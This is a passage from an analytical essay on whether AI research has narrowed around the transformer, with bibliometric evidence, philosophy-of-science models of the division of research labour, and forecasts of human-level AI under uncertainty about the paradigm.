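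Kitcher's and Strevens's models are sensitive to their assumptions. In a research summary also called *Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Michael Weisberg reports that he and Ryan Muldoon slightly weakened two key assumptions and got qualitatively different behaviour. Self-interest can divide labour well in these models, but that doesn't establish that competition among AI companies does so.

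### Copying the best solution so far

AI laboratories also copy one another's partial results, as Moonshot did when it enlarged DeepSeek V3 to make K2. Philosophers often study copying with "NK landscapes", models in which a research strategy consists of *N* yes-or-no choices and the value of each choice depends on *K* others. When *K* is zero, a researcher can improve the choices one at a time, but when *K* is large, doing so can leave the researcher with a strategy that no single change would improve, even though better strategies exist.

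For example, suppose a laboratory chooses an architecture and a set of software, and the combinations have these invented values:

| | Existing software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 8 | 6 |
| New architecture | 5 | 10 |

A laboratory that starts with the transformer and existing software gets a worse result if it changes either one alone. Only a laboratory that changes both will find the best combination, and possibly none will try if they all copy the current leader.

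Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, ran simulations of this kind and confirmed an earlier finding that more copying brings faster gains in the short term but less exploration in the long term. As a partial remedy, the philosopher Jingyi Wu proposes copying any solution better than one's own instead of the best one available. This keeps several approaches in use for longer if people don't copy too often. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, found that a mixture of followers and "mavericks" was ideal in many research domains, partly because the mavericks stimulated the followers to achieve more. *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework* (2018), which simulated scientists with four research strategies, compares such mixtures to a diversified investment portfolio.

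Fazelpour and colleagues mainly studied what happens when scientists take advice from AI. An AI system that recommended the same practices to everyone helped only when scientists used it moderately and the problem divided easily into separate parts. Otherwise the community settled too early on one approach. Advice that took account of each team's other choices worked under a much wider range of conditions. Pachocki hopes that AI will discover new methods of pre-training, but if most laboratories put the same question to a few similar models, they may all receive the same idea.

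### Measuring whether AI research has narrowed

*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2022) is an early attempt to measure whether AI research has become less varied. Its data end in August 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. The researchers started with 1.84 million papers from a website where researchers post work before peer review, and picked out those about AI by their subject categories and vocabulary. They used a program to group words that tend to occur together into topics, and kept 557 of these topics. They then measured how evenly the papers were spread across topics and how much the topics differed from one another.

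Diversity rose strongly after 2012, as deep learning spread to new uses, and levelled off from 2017, according to the measures that accounted for the number of papers on each topic. A measure that ignored paper counts followed a different course. The evidence up to 2020 therefore supports stagnation better than decline.

Klinger and colleagues also compared papers with and without an author from a company. In repeated samples of 1,000 papers, the company papers were less diverse by every measure. The difference was less clear between individual organisations, with companies clearly narrower in only three of 12 regressions using the measures that counted papers. Some elite American universities, including MIT and Stanford, were also among the narrowest institutions. On average, other papers cited the company papers about twice as often as the rest, so companies may have influenced the field's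 direction without writing most of its papers, but the data can't show that they caused others to follow.

In a much larger analysis, *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, which appeared in October 2026, Lu, Bao and colleagues examined 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025. For each year, they took the ten most distinctive words in every abstract, counted how many papers featured each word, and calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. The coefficient is zero if every word is equally common and approaches one if a few words account for nearly all the occurrences. For example, if three words appear in ten papers each and a fourth appears in 70, the coefficient is 0.45.

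It stayed close to 0.26 until 2017 and then rose to 0.33 within eight years. Inequality in citations rose too, from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69. Over the same eight years, AI's share of computer-science papers grew from 40 per cent to more than 55 per cent.

Lu and colleagues also followed 3.7 million researchers and labelled each one as AI, systems or theory for every year in which they published. They found 918,862 changes of label, of which 53.81 per cent ended in AI. Up to half of the changes could have ended there even if as many people had left AI as joined it. The figure therefore implies at least 70,000 more moves into AI than out of it, but it covers the whole period since 1990 and so does not show a change after 2017. The AI label is also broad. It includes symbolic reasoning, planning, fuzzy logic and face recognition, so a database researcher who took up symbolic reasoning would count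 as moving to AI, even though that work adds to the alternatives to the transformer.

### What keywords can and cannot show

Words are an imperfect measure of ideas. If a biologist, a lawyer and a teacher each use a language model for a different purpose, their papers may all have "language" and "model" among their main words, which makes research look more concentrated than it is. Researchers also give new meanings to old words. "Attention" was a common noun long before 2017, so its use for a new operation in neural networks would not count as a new idea. Lu and colleagues got similar results when they changed the number of keywords. Their analysis of individual ideas also gave similar results with different software and with phrases instead of single nouns. These checks make it unlikely that the pattern comes from one arbitrary setting, but they all still rely on words to measure ideas.

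Research outside a field's main topic can also grow while its share of the field shrinks. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers a year, 400 of them on its main topic, and later publishes 10,000, of which 7,000 are on the main topic. The share of papers on other topics has halved from 60 to 30 per cent, but their number has risen from 600 to 3,000. Klinger and colleagues acknowledge that their relative measures may miss such growth.

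For research risk, the number of people working on alternatives often matters more than their share of the field. The field needs a few serious attempts on other paths, and the chance that one of them works does not fall because another thousand people start fine-tuning language models. A smaller share does harm if it leaves the alternatives below the critical mass in Kitcher's model, or if reviewers and funders pay attention only to the largest topics.

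Lu and colleagues use an absolute measure. They count a noun as an idea once at least ten papers have used it in each of two successive years, and treat it as dead after three years without such use. The number of living ideas grew towards a higher ceiling after AlexNet in 2012 and again after the transformer, but later fell below the ceiling, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the transformer. They call this exhaustion, and argue that a dominant paradigm uses up the variety from which its successor would have to come. But each breakthrough also raised the ceiling, so the same data show that success creates new ideas. There are too few years of data since 2022 to tell what effect language models have had.

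The pattern also appears in structural biology, which studies the shapes of molecules such as proteins. New ideas in the field surged and then declined around the spread of cryo-electron microscopy, a way of imaging frozen molecules. That method came out of academic laboratories, which suggests that the cycle doesn't require corporate money. A second wave followed AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. AlphaFold introduced fairly few new terms but seems to have revived research on many old ones, so a dominant method can expand the range of ideas in a field as well as narrow it.

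None of this shows that the transformer caused the break in 2017. Lu and colleagues didn't test that claim, and the timing counts somewhat against it. Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer that year in a paper about machine translation, which would have taken time to change the vocabulary of all computer science. The published curve is also a three-year rolling average, which blurs the date of any change. Faster growth in AI generally, a boom in research on images, or a change in what the database covers could have contributed. There is good evidence that researchers' attention became more concentrated after about 2017, weaker evidence that the range of ideas shrank, and the weakest evidence that the transformer was responsible.

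### What sustains the concentration

The computer scientist Sara Hooker calls one cause the "hardware lottery". According to Klinger and colleagues, she argued in 2020 that whether researchers adopt an idea depends on the available hardware, software and data as well as on the idea's merits. Many of the concepts behind deep learning date from the 1950s to the 1980s, but researchers could not use them on a large scale until the 2010s. By then, chipmakers had developed graphics chips for video games, and these happened to suit neural networks. Early successes attracted money, which paid for more data and better chips, and these made the next network easier to build.

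An idea can fail because the hardware available at the time does not suit it, and such a failure is weak evidence about the idea's quality. Most current alternatives to the transformer do not have this problem, since they can run on the same chips. Hardware would be a bigger obstacle for a brain-like algorithm whose calculations did not suit graphics chips.

Shared software has a similar effect on a smaller scale. Klinger and colleagues note that large companies sponsor popular open-source packages for deep learning. A newcomer can build a transformer with tools that thousands of people have already debugged, while MiniMax and the Olmo Hybrid team had to work with immature software for linear attention. Early test results for a new design may therefore depend more on its tools than on the idea itself.

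Benchmarks also favour work that resembles what came before. A researcher with a better language model can point to a higher score on a familiar test, but LeCun's company cannot, because its models are not meant to write text. Peer reviewers could recognise unusual work that the tests miss, but they seem less sure of their judgement than they used to be. Lu and colleagues find that reviewers' confidence in their own reviews fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale between 2017 and 2025. All the reviews they studied from before 2021 come from a single conference, so part of this decline may be due to other conferences being added later.

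Some conferences now require authors to review more papers if they submit more. Lu and colleagues simulated this rule with 100 scientists, five of whom submitted about ten times as many papers as the others. The accepted papers came to cluster around those five scientists' tastes. In the simulation, a reviewer's taste counts far more than a paper's quality, so the result shows that the rule could narrow a field, but not that it has.

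Capital connects these causes, because only a few companies can afford the largest experiments. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, a blog post by the investor Dubach, quotes a later paper in which Hooker says the need for computing power "marginalized academia from meaningfully participating in AI progress". Hooker also lists small models that beat much larger ones, such as Aya 23, which outperformed BLOOM with 4.5 per cent as many weights. Smaller models could help universities take part again, but Aya 23 and BLOOM are both transformers, so cheaper models would not by themselves make designs more varied.

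Governments could pay for the paths that companies neglect. Klinger and colleagues recommend patient funding for runner-up techniques, but they expect difficulties: officials, like companies, want quick economic results, they know less than the researchers who apply for money, and their budgets are small next to those of the largest technology companies. A small budget matters less if the money goes to projects that no company would fund. In the five-laboratory example, an alternative with a 1 per cent chance of success would do more for the field than a fifth laboratory on the shared path.

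### The case for concentration

Researchers on one path learn faster because they can use one another's results. When DeepSeek published a form of attention that needs less computation, Z.ai could put it straight into GLM-5, which would have been impossible if the two companies had been working on unrelated kinds of AI. The five-laboratory example omits this benefit because it sets the chance that the path suffices at 0.6 however many laboratories follow it. If the path needed every laboratory's effort to get past some obstacle, one departure might lower that chance to 0.55, and the field's overall chance would then fall slightly below 0.6 despite the new alternative. The departure would improve the field's overall chance only if the path's own chance stayed above about 0.556.

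That is a good reason not to split a small field, but a weak one for a field as large as AI. AMI and Ineffable have raised about $2 billion between them, and giving that money to OpenAI and its rivals instead would probably not make language models much more likely to reach human level. The argument would be stronger against moving half of the industry's researchers to other approaches.

Concentration can also be efficient for the reasons Kuhn gave in his account of normal science. Researchers who share methods and standards don't have to defend their foundations in every paper, so they can work on detailed problems. They also find a paradigm's limits sooner by working intensively within it. Most astronomers who kept using Newton's theory in the decades before Einstein did useful work. Lu and colleagues reply that a field can pursue its current paradigm intensively and still preserve the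 variety from which a successor could come. They object to institutions that reward only work on the current paradigm.

Diversity has drawbacks too. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, point out that the mechanisms that preserve it can also stop a community from agreeing quickly on a theory that works. The philosopher Kevin Zollman reached a related conclusion using a model in which scientists choose between two methods and learn from one another's results. Either limiting the flow of information or giving the scientists stubborn initial beliefs kept both methods in use long enough for a fair test, but when he combined the two, the community never settled on the better method. Zollman therefore recommended "transient diversity", which ends when the evidence is good enough.

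Zollman used research on stomach ulcers to illustrate the danger of everyone believing one convincing result. Doctors had suspected since the nineteenth century that bacteria might cause ulcers, but in 1954 a study of more than 1,000 patients, using a stain that does not show bacteria well, found none living in the stomach. Hardly anyone worked on the idea again until the late 1970s, and two of those who revived it, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, won a Nobel Prize in 2005. However, papers from the decade before 1954 suggest that researchers had already given up on bacteria, so the spread of the 1954 result may have done less harm than it seems.

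There is good evidence that large transformers can write software and prove theorems, so a company that wants those abilities has little reason to start again from another design. But the evidence that the present approach can reach human-level AI is not yet good enough to stop exploring others, because nobody has shown either that this approach can provide lasting learning or that human-level AI can do without such learning.

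Defenders of concentration can also argue that alternatives will be easier to explore later. If today's models become good researchers, they could test a thousand new architectures in the time a human team needs to test one. Even partial success on the shared path would then make the other paths more likely to work. Like Pachocki's forecast, this argument is more plausible for ideas that a short experiment can test than for continual learning, and it depends on the shared path producing models good enough to help with the research.

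### Whether more success would be good

So far a higher chance of success has counted as a benefit. Goldfeder and colleagues share that view and want more diversity because they expect it to bring faster progress. But for someone who thinks human-level AI would be dangerous, moving the fifth laboratory adds four percentage points to the chance of a disaster. If the danger is the same on every path, that person would be reassured by the 40 per cent chance that all five laboratories fail.

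Others worry about new paradigms in particular. Byrnes hopes that nobody builds a brain-like AI before somebody can make it safe. He expects it to need so little computing power that many groups could build it, which would make it hard to control once the idea was public. Somebody with these fears might want the neolabs to fail while hoping that OpenAI and Anthropic succeed, especially if existing safety research did not apply to the new system.

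The field gains those four points only if the shared path fails and the new one works. LeCun's investors are paying for that outcome. To Byrnes, it could mean the sudden arrival of a powerful kind of AI that few people had prepared for. The two sides could agree on every probability in the example and still disagree about whether the fifth laboratory should move.

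## How uncertainty about the paradigm enters forecasts

In the five-laboratory example, the field's prospects depended mostly on the probability that the shared path would be enough. Forecasts of human-level AI depend on the same probability, although forecasters seldom state it. Most forecasts extend a trend in the progress of language models. This works if language models can reach human level, or if another method takes over without a long interruption.

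### Extending the task-length trend

The best-known trend comes from METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. It rates tasks by how long they take a person, and finds the length at which a model succeeds 50 or 80 per cent of the time. Forecasters often assume that this length, *H*, doubles at a steady rate:

H = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

Here *H₀* is today's task length, *t* is the time from now and *d* is the doubling time. Suppose a model can do eight-hour tasks and that length doubles every five months. In three years, its successors would do tasks of about 1,180 hours, or seven months of full-time work.

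The formula treats a seven-month task as a longer version of an eight-hour one. But a person learns a great deal during a seven-month task, and critics of the current approach doubt that a network with frozen weights can do the same. Naam adds that benchmarks favour tasks that a program can mark right or wrong, so they leave out much of the messiness of real work. Nobody knows what task length would amount to general intelligence, either.

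A new method could also make such a forecast too slow. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) judged it unlikely that models would complete month-long tasks with 80 per cent reliability by the start of 2028. It concluded that the main way AI research could be fully automated before then was a breakthrough large enough to break the trend. Critics of language models, by contrast, usually treat the need for a breakthrough as a reason to expect a long wait.

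### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" started instead from computing power, to forecast when somebody could afford to train a "transformative" AI, one with effects as large as the Industrial Revolution's. Cotra first estimated how much computation the training would take with 2020 methods, using the brain and its evolution as reference points, or anchors.

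The lowest anchor was a human lifetime. If the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, it performs 10²⁴ in a billion seconds, or 32 years. The highest, about 10⁴¹, was all the computation in our ancestors' nervous systems since nervous systems first evolved. Cotra put most of her probability on estimates in between, for training a neural network about as powerful as the brain. She then assumed that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years while chips became cheaper and companies spent more. Halving every two and a half years cuts the requirement by a factor of 16 in a decade. Cotra's median date was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

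This model assumes that new methods reduce the computation needed to reach a fixed goal at a steady rate. Forecasters can account for a sudden discovery only through their choice of anchor. Someone who expects a brain-like algorithm can put more weight on the human lifetime anchor, to which Cotra gave 5 per cent. Training runs have since passed that anchor. Training Kimi K2 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, based on about 32 billion weights used per token, 15.5 trillion tokens and the usual six operations per weight per token. K2 is not a human-level AI, so either the anchor is too low or the brain uses its computation much better than a transformer does. Byrnes would choose the second explanation.

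### The AI Futures Model

A current example is the AI Futures Model, from the forecasting group that wrote the scenario "AI 2027". It measures progress in "effective compute", which counts better software as extra computing power. If a new training method gets the same result with a tenth of the computation, effective compute rises tenfold. The model also includes a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI.

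In August 2026 the group described a simpler version with three inputs. They subtract one from the speed-up that AI gives programmers and assume that the remainder doubles at regular intervals. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, put the current speed-up at 2, the doubling time at five months, and the speed-up at which AI could replace a leading company's programmers at 20. The remainder has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so AI could replace those programmers in about May 2028 on these estimates.

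Three months later the forecasts moved sharply because of METR's 11-week study of Anthropic's internal research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's central estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast.

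Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, report that even the most aggressive version of their August model had given this less than a 4 per cent chance. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" at some point in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress. This means, roughly, AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

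They reached these dates in three ways. Extending the recent growth in AI's "research taste", or judgement about which experiments are worth running, gives July or September 2027. Extending the productivity gains that researchers report gives mid-2028. Running the full model and keeping only the simulations that match a speed-up of 1.7 gives a median of February 2027. All three methods extend recent trends in one kind of AI and will be wrong if that kind levels off, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks.

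None of these methods models the possibility that the current paradigm falls short. They count new ideas as growth in effective compute, and they assume that once AI can do all the research, it will also find the next ideas. The closest thing to an allowance for a wrong paradigm is a manual adjustment. In August, Brendan Halstead thought the model's probability that AI would automate coding by January 2035 was too high, and he lowered it from nearly 90 per cent to 80 per cent, partly to allow for "unknown unknowns".

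The forecast is also very sensitive to assumptions that have nothing to do with new paradigms. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model did, largely because the forecasters had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before fully automating it. METR's findings suggest earlier dates, but outsiders can't check them properly. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that forecasts should move earlier, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent.

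### How soon the next paradigm might come

In May 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander argued in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, that even someone who ignores these forecasts because they think language models will never reach AGI should not expect a long wait. He assumes for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new paradigm, and considers how different it would have to be from current methods. He pictures AI methods as a family tree, in which today's chatbots are close relatives and share older ancestors with all other methods based on neural networks. If AGI will use deep learning but not a transformer, the field has to go back only to 2010, by his dating, and can keep everything it had learned by then.

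Alexander estimates when the next branch will appear using Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. The transformer is nine years old, so his median for an equally important successor is nine more years. He gives it a 25 per cent chance of arriving within three years.

Both figures follow from one assumption, that we are looking at the paradigm at a random moment in its life. Let *a* be its age now, and let *u* be the share of its life that is already over, which could with equal probability be anything between 0 and 1. Its total life is then *a*/*u*. A successor arrives within *t* years if the total is no more than *a* + *t*, which happens when *u* is at least *a*/(*a* + *t*). The chance of that is

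P = 1 − a/(a + t) = t/(a + t)

For the transformer, *a* is 9, so the chance of a successor is 3/12, or 25 per cent, within three years and 9/18, or 50 per cent, within nine. It reaches 90 per cent after 81 years. The rule therefore gives a serious chance to both a quick successor and a very long wait.

The physicist Richard Gott made the same kind of argument famous in 1993. He had visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and reasoned that it had an even chance of lasting at least two years and eight months more, but no more than 24 years. It fell 20 years after his visit. This example is weak evidence for the rule, since people seldom retell the cases in which it failed.

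### Choosing the reference class

The answer depends mostly on which paradigm has to go. The table applies the formula to four entries in Alexander's history of the field.

| What a successor would have to replace | Age in 2026 | Within 3 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written reasoning (2024) | 2 | 60% | 83% |
| The transformer (2017) | 9 | 25% | 53% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 16% | 38% |
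| Multi-layer neural networks (1967) | 59 | 5% | 14% |

Each row goes with a different diagnosis, so critics can't pick one just because they prefer its answer. LeCun wants to keep deep learning but change what the network learns to predict, so the second row is reasonable for him. Byrnes thinks the brain's learning algorithm may lie outside deep learning, so the third or fourth row suits him better. The first row gives high odds only because it counts changes as small as another stage of training, which few critics would accept as a new paradigm.

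The formula also gives the chance that some successor will appear, but that successor may not supply the missing capacity. The transformer was a great improvement on recurrent networks, but it did not bring continual learning. If half of the possible successors would remove the obstacle to AGI, the chance falls from 25 per cent to about 12 per cent.

### Testing the rule

In 2018, when the transformer was one year old, the formula would have given it a one-in-nine chance of still leading the field in 2026, which it does. One such result doesn't refute the formula, especially since we are asking about the transformer because it survived, but it shows how quickly the formula predicts young paradigms will be replaced.

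A forecaster could instead assume that breakthroughs arrive at a constant average rate. If the median wait is again nine years, the chance of a successor within three years is 21 per cent, close to Alexander's figure. With that median, the choice between the two rules therefore makes little difference to the short-term forecast. It matters more over longer periods. After 30 years, the constant rate gives a 90 per cent chance of a successor, compared with 77 per cent under Lindy's Law.

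That median depends only on the transformer's age. It does not account for how many people are looking for a successor, how much they can spend, or whether the easy ideas have already been found. Alexander responds to the last point by arguing that growth in the number of researchers usually makes up for ideas getting harder to find. Since AI research has grown exceptionally fast, he treats the Lindy estimate as an upper bound on the wait. His argument is plausible for research in general, but AI researchers have concentrated on the current approach, so the number looking for a replacement may have grown much less than the number working in AI.

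The history Alexander gives also contains a 43-year gap between multi-layer networks in 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010. Researchers in those decades lacked the data and chips to make large networks work. Researchers today have both, so another gap that long seems less likely, but further progress could require something nobody has thought to build.

### From invention to use

Even a successful invention takes time to develop. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but Alexander thinks that companies spent most of that time scaling up, which they would not have to do again. A lab that believed in a new method in 2030 could give it enormous computing power immediately.

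This removes one source of delay, but earlier changes faced others. MiniMax could not be sure that results from small hybrid models would hold in large ones, and the Olmo team found that a post-training recipe made for one architecture did not suit the next. LeCun proposed JEPA in 2022 while at a company with plenty of chips, and four years later JEPA's developers still disagree about the training objective. If development takes two years, a working system can exist within three years only if somebody makes the invention in the first year. The formula's result then drops from 25 per cent to 10 per cent.

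Commercial habits could add to the delay. A reader replying to Alexander on Astral Codex Ten pointed out that if a model learned continually at each customer's office, every customer would end up with a different version and have to start again whenever the developer released a better one. On this view, companies neglect continual learning because frequent new releases serve them better, and they would take it up if those releases stopped improving.

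The longest argument about this gap took place in October 2025 on an online forum for effective altruists. A sceptic put the chance of AGI within seven years at less than 0.1 per cent, and thought it extremely unlikely that AGI could be built in that time even if somebody soon found the right paradigm. Another member replied that the approach behind language models existed in only a paper or two in 2018. Within seven years it had attracted hundreds of billions of dollars and solved new problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the member said almost everyone in 2018 would have called absurd. The member also argued that a new paradigm would start with far more computing power and better tools than existed in 2018.

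The sceptic had a good answer. Language models had not reached AGI by 2025, so if they are a path to it, seven years were not enough. If they are not, their history shows only that a method can make great progress in seven years, not that it can reach AGI in that time. Forum members also disagreed about how many of the tools built since 2018 would work for a method unlike deep learning.

The example therefore doesn't show that seven years would be enough, but it does make 0.1 per cent very hard to defend. By Lindy's Law, a successor to the transformer has a 5/14, or 36 per cent, chance of arriving within five years, which leaves two for development. To keep the total probability below 0.1 per cent, the chance of finishing in those two years would have to be under one in 350, and a single historical case can't justify that much confidence. Some of the sceptic's evidence is also out of date.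 The post said that language models had not managed scientific discovery and would fail at an unfamiliar video game, but by the end of 2026 they had succeeded at both.

The dispute was partly about how to define AGI. The sceptic required it to learn from as few examples as a person does, and today's models are far from doing that, however much useful work they can do.

### Combining the two cases

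A forecaster who is unsure about the paradigm can estimate each case separately and take a weighted average. The inputs below are illustrative. The question is whether AGI, meaning AI that matches humans across nearly all cognitive work, will exist by the end of 2032. "Suffices" means that the present recipe produces AGI with at most modest changes, such as a routine for updating the model's weights.

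If the recipe suffices, suppose the chance of AGI by then is 70 per cent. If it doesn't, somebody has to find a successor within four years and develop it in the remaining two. For the transformer, the formula puts the first step at 4/13, or 31 per cent. With an even chance for the second, this case comes to about 15 per cent. If *s* is the chance that the recipe suffices,

P(AGI by end of 2032) = 0.70 s + 0.15 (1 − s)

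Someone who gives the recipe a 60 per cent chance of sufficing gets 48 per cent, and someone who gives it 30 per cent gets 32. Even someone sure that it will fail gets 15 per cent, which supports Alexander's point that doubting language models is not enough to rule out AGI soon. The doubt should still matter a lot, because going from certainty that the recipe suffices to certainty that it doesn't cuts the chance by more than three quarters.

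The next table starts from the 48 per cent estimate and changes one input at a time.

| Input (starting value) | Low value → result | High value → result |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe suffices (60%) | 30% → 32% | 90% → 65% |
| AGI by 2032 if it suffices (70%) | 50% → 36% | 90% → 60% |
| Successor found within four years (31%) | 20% → 46% | 67% → 55% |
| Successor developed within two years (50%) | 20% → 44% | 90% → 53% |

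The result depends most on the belief that the recipe suffices, and next on how fast it would get there. The choice of reference class changes the result by only nine points, even between replacing deep learning (20 per cent) and replacing the two-year-old reasoning method (67 per cent), although it looked important in the previous table. But for someone who starts with a 30 per cent belief that the recipe suffices, development time matters more than the speed of the present recipe. Raising the chance assigned to development time from 20 to 90 per cent moves that person's result from 25 to 40 per cent.

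The calculation leaves out some routes to success, such as a successor found in 2027, which would have five years for development instead of two. Including these routes would raise the 15 per cent figure, but allowing for the possibility that the next paradigm also fails to reach AGI would lower it.

### Why a new paradigm could bring a jump

A new paradigm could change how suddenly AI improves, as well as the dates in a forecast. Alexander expects progress to be continuous, because he thinks that if scaling stalls, laboratories will try proposals they already have. After a few months of confusion, he expects one of those proposals to continue from where language models stopped, at about the same rate. Something similar happened on a small scale when reasoning models kept progress going while gains from pre-training were slow. But those models still used pre-trained transformers, so the episode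 is weak evidence about how a change of learning algorithm would affect progress.

Byrnes expects a jump in capability, and estimates that getting from a system that seems irrelevant to one that is superintelligent will take between zero and 30 person-years of research. In his scenario, small groups publish little-noticed papers about toy models until one group finds the last missing piece.

One of his two main reasons is that computing power would not limit the new method. He points out that even recurrent networks and transformers follow different scaling curves, so we can infer little about another kind of learner from the curves for language models. He guesses that the new kind could reach human level with a thousandth of the computation that companies used to train language models in 2022. The chips to go far beyond that already exist.

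The other is that a real learner would not need a separate engineering project for each skill. For example, Byrnes expects that a developer preparing a language model to run a restaurant would collect emails and files from successful restaurateurs, or build a simulated restaurant for it to practise in. A human owner learns by running the restaurant. If one algorithm can learn any job that way, its inventors have little left to do once it works.

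If Byrnes is right, language-model benchmarks would give almost no warning, because the new systems would score badly or not be tested until shortly before they overtook everything else. His view also changes the mixture for the person who gives the recipe a 30 per cent chance of sufficing, from 32 per cent to 43, if development within two years is certain once somebody has the idea. But Byrnes doesn't expect the idea so soon. He usually puts superintelligence 5 to 25 years away, which from 2025 means 2030 to 2050, and most of that range falls after 2032.

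The most important objection in the replies to Byrnes's post is that inventions rarely arrive complete. Somebody should have a weaker version of the algorithm before the full one, and a company could combine it with a language model and sell the result. Progress might then speed up, but people would have warning. AI has usually developed this way, and hybrid models show that laboratories do adopt part of a rival idea before adopting all of it. The objection would fail if the algorithm were useless until its last piece was in place, but Byrnes has not shown that.

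Other readers doubted that so little computation would be enough. The brain has about 100 trillion connections. If each one needs a single byte, the total is 100 terabytes, thousands of times what a gaming graphics card can hold. The comparison is rough, because a connection in the brain may not correspond to a weight in a network, but Byrnes still has to explain how the brain's knowledge could fit in so little memory. Another reader argued that several alternatives to the transformer have matched it without clearly beating it, which suggests that they share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. Someone replied that the bottleneck may come from the whole approach, which is what Byrnes believes.

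A third group questioned the dates. One reader asked why, if language models fizzle out, anyone should expect something better within ten years, when neuroscientists have been looking for the brain's algorithm for so long. The best answer was that computing is getting cheaper. A training run of 3 × 10²³ operations, roughly a human lifetime's worth, cost about $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 by 2030, so many more groups will be able to experiment at the scale of a brain. Even so, the person who made this argument didn't think it justified more than about a 25 per cent chance of AGI within ten years. Lindy's Law implies a 53 per cent chance of a successor to the transformer over the same period. AGI is harder to achieve than a successor, but the gap still suggests that forecasters who use the formula should also consider what finding a successor would require.

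### Whether AI could find the next paradigm

So far the two cases in the mixture have been separate, but the present recipe might fail to reach AGI and still produce AI systems that are good at AI research, which could then find the next recipe. The AI Futures Model deals with the problem of new methods in this way. Byrnes disagrees, and expects language models to help about as much as earlier tools such as programming libraries did.

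The best public data on this come from *Research acceleration* (2026), which OpenAI published in November. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), the company warns that some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over.

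Agents' success also depends on the kind of work. They completed 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35 per cent of those that involved launching one, and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports success rates of 58 per cent for analysis and 43 per cent for building research infrastructure, and says that agents still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments.

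Few of these tasks resemble finding a paradigm. In these tasks, a researcher has already chosen the question, the work takes less than a day, and somebody can soon tell whether it succeeded. Someone proposing a new paradigm has to choose the question, work on it for months or years, and persuade others that the usual measures of success are wrong. OpenAI's September report divided AI research into six phases, starting with choosing a direction. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that agents had become more common in implementation and experiments but still rarely did high-level planning.

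The clearest evidence is about where ideas came from. Infobae reports that OpenAI's pre-training researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited it with key insights, and another had an idea that began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas in their areas. Two models are too few to show a trend, and all of these ideas improved the existing approach. Still, contributing to a central idea is much closer to finding a new paradigm than monitoring a training run is.

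These accounts also cast some doubt on the earliest of the AI Futures dates. In the simulations behind the February 2027 median, AI typically matched a median researcher's research taste by September 2026. Some of OpenAI's researchers told the company that its agents still lack taste and produce "AI slop" that needs close checking. But Anthropic's internal models may be better, and one OpenAI researcher had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

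How much agents would speed up the search for a new paradigm depends on how much of the search is building and testing rather than deciding what to try. Suppose the search would take people ten years, with two spent deciding and eight building and testing. If agents make the building and testing ten times as fast, the search takes 2.8 years. If deciding takes eight of the ten years instead, the search takes 8.2 years. METR saw no significant bottlenecks to further progress at Anthropic, according to The Indian Express, but it measured progress along the existing path, where researchers have already done most of the deciding.

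If AI doubles the pace of the search in the mixture, four years of looking count as eight, and the chance of a successor in time rises from 4/13 (31 per cent) to 8/17 (47 per cent). The forecast then rises from 32 to 37 per cent for someone who gives the present recipe a 30 per cent chance of sufficing, and from 48 to 51 per cent for someone who gives it 60 per cent. Because the forecast changes more for the person who doubts the recipe more, sceptics have the most reason to watch whether language models are becoming good at research.

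## What safety planning assumes about the paradigm

A forecaster who is unsure about the paradigm can average the possible cases. A safety team has to build particular tools, and most of them rely on some feature of today's models. How much of that work would survive depends on which of three cases holds when AI becomes dangerous:

1. The present recipe persists. Developers still pre-train on text and freeze the weights before release. Swapping some attention layers for linear ones, as in Kimi K3, changes little for safety.
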